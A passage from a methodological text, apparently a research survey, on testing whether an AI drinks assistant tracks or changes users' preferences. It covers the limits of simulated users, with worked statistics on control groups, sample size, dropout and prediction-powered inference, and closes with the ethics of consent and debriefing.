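For changing preferences, the pattern of change is the assumption most likely to be circular. Suppose a developer simulates Kate with scores that move in random steps of 0.1 points per answer, then searches for the best discount factor. It will be about 0.95, but with steps of 0.2 points it would be about 0.90. The search recovers the rate of change that the developer chose, so it cannot show how fast the real Kate's taste for tea changes. Son and colleagues' constructed drift, which suits recency weighting,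 has the same limitation.

A circular test can still expose mistakes in the code, and a method that can't track a simulated user who fits its assumptions has a serious problem. The test becomes more informative when the simulated user breaks those assumptions, for instance by reverting to an old preference in a test of discounting.

### Agreement between simulators

Comparing results from several language models can't reveal an error they all share, because the models agree on the wrong answer. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) had six models answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, and compared the answers with real surveys. Errors common to all six models accounted for 58% of the variance in error.

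Human data can reveal the shared error. Zerhoudi measured it for each question in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Subtracting errors measured on unrelated questions made the estimates worse.

Differences between countries were easier to check than the level of opinion in any one country. About 65% of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled out when one country's estimate was subtracted from another's. Disagreement between the models was also a better warning sign of the remaining error. But the simulated difference between two countries was clearly within ten percentage points of the real one in only 20% of cases and clearly outside that margin in 32%. The samples were too small to tell in the rest. The study concerns national opinion, where errors in simulating individuals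 can average out.

### Simulators trained on human behaviour

A fair objection is that much of this evidence comes from simple methods and ageing models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Kirk and colleagues describe prompting it with a profile as relatively naive. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) explains that the limits of prompted general-purpose models have led researchers to train specialised simulators. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) cites concurrent work in which a smaller fine-tuned model simulated users better than frontier models did.

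Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, provide the most detailed evidence. They collected 216,000 real responses from 26,000 people, including book reviews, comments on news videos and replies to Reddit posts. Training an ordinary model to imitate such text tends to reproduce its surface, such as a fondness for emojis. Their model also learns to describe what lies behind a response:

1. Given a profile and a post, the model writes a short description of the user's state on one of six dimensions: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion or way of communicating.
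2. Another language model scores how well that description fits what the real person wrote.
3. Reinforcement learning raises the scores of both these descriptions and the full responses.

The new method beat the best alternatives by an average of 16.3% on a score for how well simulated responses matched real ones. In a live test, 111 people each wrote a reply to a Reddit post and compared it with replies from three simulators. The new method's reply was rated mostly similar or nearly identical to their own by 55.9% of participants, versus 45.0% for the best alternative.

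These are real improvements, measured against people's actual responses, but the average match score was still only 13.2 out of 100. It is hard to say how far that is from the best possible score, because a person might not reproduce their own response either, as Wu and colleagues note, and the score has no human ceiling like the one in PRISM-X. A convincing reply to one post is also easier to simulate than a person's choices over several months.

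A newer general-purpose model helped less in the design tests. Agreement on the most popular design rose from 53% with GPT-4.1 to 65% with GPT-5.2, but Kuric and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement.

### Why change is harder to simulate

Simulating Kate's current preferences more accurately would not necessarily reproduce how they change. Her preferences change because she starts a new job, gets tired of tea or reads about caffeine. A simulated user has no experiences outside the experiment, so its preferences change only when somebody programs the change or when the underlying model is inconsistent.

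Zheng, Ma and colleagues' *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) tests assistants that guide someone through cooking and other tasks, using simulated users programmed to make mistakes and change their plans at scheduled points. When one of these events is due, the software takes over the user's actions and privately tells the language model playing the user that the event is there to test the assistant. This is a sensible way to find out whether an assistant can cope with a change of plan, but it can't show when or why people change their plans. The paper's measure of the assistant's quality agreed with human preferences 78.5% of the time, which validates the measure but not the simulated changes.

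A language model's inconsistency can also look like a preference change. Suppose a simulated Kate likes tea and coffee equally but favours the first option as strongly as GPT-4o did in its own PRISM-X conversations, by about six to one. She picks tea 86% of the time when the menu lists tea first. If the assistant starts listing coffee first, she picks coffee 86% of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit would show a swing of 3.7 points, though her preferences never changed. Shuffling the menu removes this error, but a language model may be sensitive to other details of the prompt that researchers did not think to vary.

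A simulated user can also be swayed by what the assistant says, which looks more like influence. But the researcher is then observing how readily a language model agrees with text in its prompt. Kuric and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yoon and others in which simulated film viewers were unrealistically willing to accept recommendations. An experiment with such users would exaggerate how much an assistant can change people's tastes.

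Some improvements in simulation may make this problem worse. Researchers usually want simulated users to stay in character, so they refine profiles or train models to keep them consistent. This makes a persona more believable in a single conversation, but it also keeps the persona's preferences fixed. *OmniSimulator* (2026) observes that most studies pay less attention to long records of real behaviour, which depend on changing states as well as a static persona. For most of their datasets, Wu and colleagues build each profile from at most the first 20 responses a person wrote. Their Amazon reviewers wrote an average of 192 reviews each, so a profile may describe a reviewer's tastes from long before the reviews it is used to predict.

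Giving the simulated user a life event and letting the language model work out the consequences would be more realistic, if models could do it reliably. The HorizonBench results suggest that they often can't, even when they read only the relevant conversations. A model that can't tell which preference an event has changed may also struggle to act out the change.

None of these comparisons tests simulated changes in preference against real changes in the same people. PRISM-X has participants from both 2023 and 2025, but its simulation used the 2023 profiles to predict the 2025 rankings in one step, and did not examine which preferences had changed. A direct test would give the simulator a person's earlier answers and an account of what had happened since, then compare the changes it predicted with the person's actual changes.

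Such a test would have to score changed preferences separately. Suppose 15% of people's choices between two options reverse over a few months. A simulator whose users never change their minds would match 85% of the later answers. One that reverses 15% of choices at random would match only 74.5%. The first simulator would therefore score higher on overall accuracy, although it would be useless for testing a method meant to detect change.

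## Designing human studies of changing preferences

Suppose a company has built Kate's drinks assistant and wants to know whether it follows its users' preferences or changes them. The company can't tell from the logs, because if Kate orders more coffee every week and the assistant predicts her orders better every week, the assistant may have either followed her taste or shaped it. The company therefore runs an experiment in an office café, where participants order a drink every weekday for four weeks.

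| Element of the study | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| Repeating a question within a session | Taking random error for a changed preference |
| Repeating it in later sessions | Missing a change because each person answered only once |
| A group without the assistant | Blaming the assistant for changes that would have happened anyway |
| A group with a non-adaptive assistant | Blaming adaptation for the effect of hearing about drinks every day |
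| Random order and position | Taking a habit of picking the left-hand drink for a taste |
| Blinding | Taking people's expectations of a clever assistant for its effects |
| A follow-up after use ends | Taking a passing effect for a lasting one |

### Three groups

A computer assigns each participant at random to one of three groups. The no-assistant group orders from a plain menu. The fixed-assistant group talks to an assistant that suggests drinks but never learns from the answers. The adaptive group gets the assistant the company wants to test.

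The no-assistant group shows how much tastes change over four weeks of weather, news and new jobs. On average, it approximates the inaction policy that Carroll and colleagues use to define influence. The fixed-assistant group shows what daily talk about drinks does by itself. To make the comparison fair, the company can give each person in this group the same suggestions that the adaptive assistant made to someone else. Both groups then hear about the same drinks equally often, but only the adaptive group's suggestions respond to the person. If 8% of answers change without an assistant, 10% with the fixed one and 15% with the adaptive one, exposure accounts for 2 percentage points and adaptation for 5.

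The fixed assistant has to stay fixed, which is hard to ensure with a language model. If Kate asks it to remember that she dislikes tea, it may comply. Kirk and colleagues tested for this kind of change while preparing their four-week trial of relationship-seeking chatbots. They simulated users who asked a chatbot to change its manner partway through a conversation. Chatbots whose manner was set by a prompt shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than 0.25 points for those that used a strong steering vector. They also ran a pilot with 297 people to check that users noticed the intended differences and that the replies stayed coherent.

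The company can also run its learning algorithm in the no-assistant group without showing participants its output. The algorithm receives the same answers and predicts the next order. Its accuracy in this group must come from tracking, because it cannot influence anyone. If it is more accurate in the adaptive group, the assistant may have made people more predictable.

### Sessions and repeated questions

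Participants answer questions without the assistant in three sessions, held before the four weeks, on the last day, and a month after use ends. Six drink comparisons appear twice in each session, scattered among other questions. Keswani and colleagues used the same pattern of repeats in their kidney study.

The two kinds of repeat make it possible to separate error from change. Let $e$ be the share of repeated answers that differ within a session and $d$ the share that differ between the first session and the last. If a share $c$ of preferences has reversed and the new ones are as strong as the old, then

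$$d = (1-c)\,e + c\,(1-e), \qquad c = \frac{d-e}{1-2e}$$

If 10% of answers differ within a session and 15% differ between sessions, about 6% of preferences have reversed. The company should calculate $e$ separately for each group, because an assistant that only makes people less certain would raise both percentages.

People who recognise a repeated question may copy their earlier answer, which lowers $e$ and so exaggerates the change. Shuffling the questions and swapping the drinks' positions makes repeats harder to recognise. Swapping the positions also exposes anyone who always taps the left-hand drink, who would otherwise seem to have perfectly stable tastes.

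If sessions are a day apart, tastes have little time to change and participants can easily remember their old answers. If sessions are widely spaced, more participants drop out and more preferences change for reasons outside the study. Those outside reasons affect all three groups alike, so they add noise without favouring any group. Keswani and colleagues left up to three days between sessions and suggest studying longer periods, where they expect larger changes. For the café, a quick rating of coffee and tea every Friday can show when a change began. Asking more often would give people practice in deciding, which can itself form a preference.

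The follow-up is easy to neglect. In the chatbot trial, people who had used a relationship-seeking version for four weeks scored 5.8 points higher, on a 100-point scale, on their intention to seek AI companionship. But they answered on the last day of use, so the trial can't show whether the difference lasted. Only the people who had a single conversation answered again after a month without the chatbot, and among them the difference of 1.3 points was not statistically significant. Kirk and colleagues also recruited these people separately instead of randomly assigning participants to one conversation or many, which weakens comparisons between the two groups. The café study avoids both problems by randomising everyone together and questioning all three groups again after a month.

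Blinding can only be partial. The no-assistant group will know it has no assistant, but the company needn't tell the other two groups which version they have, though they may still guess. In the chatbot trial, people whose chatbot could remember earlier conversations rated its memory at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for those whose chatbot could not. Warmth also misled people, who rated the relationship-seeking versions without memory 13.2 points more personalised than the other versions without memory. Asking people at the end which version they think they had would show how well the blinding worked. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues gave the models new anonymous labels for every topic, so that an opinion formed about "Model A" could not carry over to the next topic.

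### One assistant per person, or all of them

PRISM-X had every participant compare all four models. This within-person design removes differences between people, such as a tendency to rate everything highly. If people's scores for two assistants correlate at 0.5, this design needs only a quarter as many participants as a between-group design, in which each person uses one assistant. It works well for finding out which assistant's suggestions people currently prefer.

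Having each person use both assistants works badly for studying lasting influence. If Kate spent a month with the adaptive assistant and came to prefer coffee, she would take that preference into her month with the fixed one. Researchers often put a break between two treatments and vary which comes first. This is sound if the effect of the first treatment wears off during the break, but researchers can't assume that in the café study, which tests whether effects last.

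The café study therefore gives each person one version and compares their later answers with their earlier ones. This recovers part of the saving in participants. If people's first and last ratings correlate at 0.6, adjusting for the first rating reduces the number needed by 36%.

### What to measure

Predictive accuracy is the obvious measure of how well a program tracks changing preferences, but it needs a standard of comparison. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a 2024 study by Park and others that divided a simulator's accuracy by people's success in reproducing their own answers two weeks later. On a general social survey, the ratio was 85%. A program can score above 100% on this measure without detecting any change in what a person wants. If Kate picks her usual drink 80% of the time, two of her answers match 68% of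 the time. A program that always predicts her usual drink is right 80% of the time, for a ratio of 118%.

Current satisfaction is easy to measure and matters to users, but it can't show whether an assistant learned Kate's taste or changed it.

To measure later endorsement, the company shows Kate at the follow-up how her choices have changed and asks whether she is glad they did. By then she has spent a month away from the assistant, but a lasting change in her preferences would still affect her judgement. The first session should therefore ask which changes she would welcome, so that the study also takes her original preferences into account. The no-assistant group should answer the same questions, because people may approve of almost any change in themselves.

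Choices with real stakes are the best main outcome. At the end of each session, the café picks one of Kate's answers at random and serves her that drink. Any answer might count, so she could miss a drink she wanted by answering carelessly. PRISM-X used a related method, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, to ask what people would pay for each model. In its usual form, a person names the highest price they would pay, and a computer draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than theirs, they buy at the drawn price. They risk paying too much if they overstate their highest price and missing a good deal if they understate it. In PRISM-X the purchase was hypothetical, and Kirk and colleagues recommend that future studies use real stakes.

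Behaviour and self-reports can give different results. At the end of the chatbot trials, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or take time, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the chatbot. The 44% who said goodbye had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than those who left (65.6 against 35.9 out of 100). But the relationship-seeking versions, which had made people sadder on average, did not get significantly more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones. This was partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, and 15.8% of them felt more negative about it afterwards. People can say goodbye out of politeness or curiosity as well as attachment.

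The café study's main outcome is whether a real-stakes choice on the last day differs from the same choice at the start. The company should also record whether changed answers moved towards the drinks the assistant had suggested. It should be prepared for fewer changed answers, since an assistant that keeps serving Kate her old favourite could stop her taste from developing.

### How many people

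The main comparison is between the adaptive and fixed assistants. Suppose the company expects 10% of answers to change with the fixed assistant and wants to detect a rise to 15% with the adaptive one. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With one repeated question per person, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.85\big]}{(0.15-0.10)^2} \approx 680$$

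The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% risk and 80% power. The expression in square brackets is the sum of each group's variance for a single changed-or-unchanged answer.

Six questions per person give more information, though less than six times as much, because someone who changes one answer is more likely to change others. If the outcomes of $m$ questions correlate at $\rho$ within a person, the required number of people is multiplied by

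$$\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m} = \frac{1+5\times 0.2}{6} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Asking each person six questions reduces the requirement to about 230 people per group if the correlation between a person's answers is 0.2. Each further question helps less, and even an unlimited number would still require about 140 people per group. With a correlation of 0.5, six questions would require about 400, so the correlation is worth estimating in a pilot.

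The required sample size counts only people who finish the study, so recruitment has to allow for dropout. In the kidney study, about a third of the people who passed the attention checks completed three sessions. At that rate, the café study must recruit about 690 people per group, or 2,070 in total. Among all participants in the kidney study, including those who failed the checks, 29% completed three sessions, which would raise the figure to about 800 per group. The chatbot trial kept 91.2% of the people who began using a chatbot, and at that rate about 250 per group would be enough.

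The required sample size also depends on which effects the company wants to detect. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12.5% would take about 830 finishers per group instead of 230. If the comparison between the fixed assistant and no assistant matters equally, the company can split the 5% false-positive risk between the two tests, which raises 230 to about 280.

### When the people who leave are different

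Recruiting extra people makes up for those who drop out, but it doesn't make those who stay representative. Suppose an adaptive assistant has no effect on people's preferences. In every group, 80% of people have steady tastes and change 5% of their answers, while 20% have changeable tastes and change 30%, so the average is 10%. With a fixed assistant, a third of each type stays to the end, and the observed average is the correct 10%. The adaptive assistant soon runs out of new suggestions for steady people, so only a quarter of them stay, while two-thirds of changeable people find it interesting and stay. The observed average is then 15%, even though the assistant changed no one's preferences.

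| | Steady people who stay | Changeable people who stay | Everyone who stays | Changed answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed assistant | 33% | 33% | 33% | 10% |
| Adaptive assistant | 25% | 67% | 33% | 15% |

The company would find the effect it was looking for even though the assistant changed nobody's preferences. Comparing dropout rates would not reveal this error, because both groups keep a third of their members.

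Comparing the first-session answers of those who left and those who stayed may reveal the problem. The company can then use inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to finishers who resemble the people who left. Kirk and colleagues used such weights as one check on their trial's results. But weighting corrects only for differences that the first session measured. If that session did not distinguish steady people from changeable ones, the false effect would remain.

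Researchers can also calculate how much dropout could distort a result. If a third of a group stays and 10% of their answers change, the figure for the whole group could be anywhere from 3% to 70%, depending on what the others would have answered. If 91.2% stay, the range is 9% to 18%. This is still wider than the 5-point effect, but only because it includes the case where everyone who left would have changed every answer.

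Preventing dropout is therefore more useful than correcting for it. Kirk and colleagues paid a fixed hourly wage with bonuses for completed weeks, and let people miss one session a week. They also ran their attention checks before assigning anyone to a chatbot, so excluding people who failed could not make the groups differ. In the café's study, some people may quit because the assistant annoys them, which is part of its effect, so the café should keep surveying people who stop using the assistant and analyse them in the group to which the computer assigned them.

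### Average change and individual change

Before collecting any data, the company should preregister the study by publishing its hypotheses and analysis plan. A study like this produces dozens of possible outcomes. Even if an assistant had no effect on any of 20 independent outcomes, there would be a 64% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. The plan should specify the main outcome and comparison, and how the company will handle missed sessions and failed attention checks.

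Researchers can depart from a preregistered plan if they disclose the change. Kirk and colleagues had planned to compare the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions in their trial as two categories. They then fitted curves across all five strengths, reported the departure from the plan, and confirmed that the planned analysis gave similar results.

A mixed-effects model can analyse the Friday ratings. It combines effects common to a group with effects particular to each person. Let $Y_{it}$ be how strongly person $i$ prefers coffee to tea in week $t$, and let $A_i$ be 1 for the adaptive assistant and 0 for the fixed one:

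$$Y_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_i + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 A_i t + u_{0i} + u_{1i}t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The average person with the fixed assistant changes by $\beta_2$ points a week, and the adaptive assistant adds $\beta_3$ to that rate. The terms $u_{0i}$ and $u_{1i}$ describe how far person $i$'s starting point and rate of change differ from the average, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the error in a single rating. Without the person-specific terms, the analysis would treat four ratings from Kate as coming from four people, and so overstate the precision of its estimates.

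Because $\beta_3$ is an average, it can be zero even if the adaptive assistant influences every user. This would happen if the assistant moved half its users 2 points a week towards coffee and the other half 2 points a week towards tea. The spread of $u_{1i}$ would then be wider in the adaptive group. The equation is usually fitted with one spread for all groups, so the company should allow the spread to differ between them.

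Kirk and colleagues used individual rates of change to classify participants, and found that 23.0% liked the chatbot less over time while their sadness at the end of conversations grew. This pattern was more common with the relationship-seeking versions, with an estimated one additional case for every 23 people who used such a version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The categories are crude because they depend only on whether each rate was positive or negative, so even a tiny change counts as a rise or fall. Each person also had only four weekly ratings of sadness. The comparison between groups is still informative, but it can't show which people the chatbot affected.

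### Adding simulated answers to human ones

Recruiting 2,000 people is expensive, and the company may want to use a language model to simulate some of them. Simply replacing people is risky even when the model is accurate. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and others in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. Using its labels in a regression as if they were real still biased the result by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the model's errors are related to what the study compares. If a simulator slightly overpredicted change for users of an adaptive assistant, the café study would show an effect even if none existed.

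Prediction-powered inference uses a small human sample to correct a large simulated one. For an average, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y - \lambda\,\big(\bar f_{\text{people}} - \bar f_{\text{profiles}}\big)$$

where $\bar Y$ is the average answer of $n$ real people, $\bar f_{\text{people}}$ is the model's average prediction for those same people, and $\bar f_{\text{profiles}}$ is its average prediction for $N$ further profiles. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the predictions count.

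Suppose 60% of 200 real participants choose coffee. The model predicts 70% for them and 66% for 5,000 other profiles. According to the model, the 200 happen to choose coffee 4 percentage points more often than the wider population. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate becomes 60% minus 4 points, or 56%. The model overstated the share choosing coffee by 10 points among the real participants, but if it overstates the share by the same amount for the other profiles, the error cancels in the subtraction.

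The benefit depends on the correlation $\rho$ between predictions and real answers. With the best choice of $\lambda$, the human sample is worth as much as a larger one of size

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\,\dfrac{N}{N+n}}$$

If the predictions are useless, the best $\lambda$ is zero and the human estimate is unchanged. Gains so far have been small. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 predicted decisions in moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. By the formula above, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. With that correlation, the café study would need about 200 finishers per group instead of 230. Doubling the effective size of the human sample would require a correlation of at least 0.71. Better models may help, but people contradict themselves, which limits how predictable their answers can be.

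The method also has to predict the outcome being studied, which in the café example is whether a person's answer changed. A simulator that predicts who likes coffee but not who will switch would add nothing.

The real participants and the simulated profiles must come from the same population, or researchers must reweight them to match. This is a problem if two-thirds of the real participants drop out and the simulated ones never do. The model must not have trained on the participants' answers, and the samples must be large enough for the statistical approximations to work. Even if these assumptions hold, Hullman and colleagues point out that no method guarantees an unbiased estimate in a single finite sample. They also object that once a study has enough people to estimate the model's errors reliably, those people may be enough to answer the question without the model.

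### Which stages need people

Simulation is most useful before the main study. Researchers can use simulated participants to find a broken menu or an ambiguous question, and can invent data with a known effect to check whether the planned analysis recovers it. Hullman and colleagues regard such exploratory uses as less risky because the final test still relies on human participants.

Using language models to choose which ideas to test in people is not straightforward. Cui and others replicated 156 experiments with language models, which reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Suppose a company had 100 versions of an assistant, 10 of which influenced users, and screened them using a model with these rates. The model would flag about 8 of the 10 and 75 of the other 90.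 Only about 10% of the flagged versions would influence users, the same share as before the screening. Ranking versions by the size of the simulated effect may work better, since simulated and human effect sizes correlated at roughly 0.5 and 0.85 in two large comparisons.

Researchers can use disagreement between simulators to help decide what to check with people first. In his study of national opinion surveys, Zerhoudi set aside the 20% of simulated differences between countries on which six models disagreed most. Among the differences that the data could settle, this lowered the share with unacceptable errors from 63.7% to 54.8%. Because more than half still had unacceptable errors, agreement between models doesn't justify skipping the human study.

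Simulated users can also help train an assistant, but the gains may be partly specific to the simulator. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model to guide simulated cooks. Its success rate rose by 8.9 percentage points when the cook was played by the same language model as in training, and by 3.3 points in a separate evaluation with a newer language model. Any claim that an assistant tracks real people's preferences, or does not influence them, needs data from real people.

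### Experiments that may change what people want

The café study tests whether an assistant changes people's preferences, so it may change what some participants like. Drinks are a good subject because a new liking for coffee is mostly harmless and easy to reverse. A study of political views or close relationships would need much stronger justification.

Before they consent, participants should know that some versions of the assistant may affect what they like. But telling them that it may push them towards coffee would make them watch for this and spoil the measurement. A reasonable compromise is to disclose the kind of effect and its likely size, but withhold its direction and each participant's group until the study ends. Consent also usually rests on the assumption that the person who signs is the best judge of the outcome. If the assistant changes Kate's preferences, she may later approve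 of something she would have refused at the start, so researchers can't treat that approval as a substitute for prior consent.

Two review bodies approved the chatbot trial. Every conversation had a button for reporting harm and ending the session, which participants used only for technical problems. Participants received educational material each week, and at the end the researchers explained the purpose of the study and offered resources on relationships with AI. Afterwards, 93.2% said they had enjoyed taking part. That is reassuring about their experience but is weak evidence about lasting effects, since people can enjoy something that harms them.

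Some effects in that trial would be worth following up for the participants' sake. Four weeks with a relationship-seeking version raised belief that AI systems are actually conscious by 4.9 points out of 100, compared with the relationship-avoiding versions. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. About one additional user in 23 came to want the chatbot more while liking it less because of the version they got, which would be about ten people in a group of 230. In the café, the month-later session can also serve as a safety check, with further contact for anyone who reports a problem.

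Debriefing conflicts with the follow-up session. If the company tells Kate on the last day that her assistant favoured coffee, she may correct for it, and the follow-up will measure the effect of the debriefing as well as that of the assistant. Waiting a month to tell her leaves her under an influence she doesn't know about. For drinks, a delay is acceptable if she agreed to it in advance. Where the stakes are higher, participants should get the explanation immediately, even though researchers will then learn less about how long the effect would have lasted. The explanation should include participants' answers from before and after using the assistant, so that they can see what changed and decide whether to keep the change.

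The company should also set limits before the study starts. It can cap how long participants use the assistant, exclude people for whom caffeine is dangerous, and give someone outside the project the authority to review the results each week and stop the study. Participants who leave early should keep the pay they have earned. Bonuses for staying reduce dropout, but a large one could keep someone using an assistant she would rather stop using.
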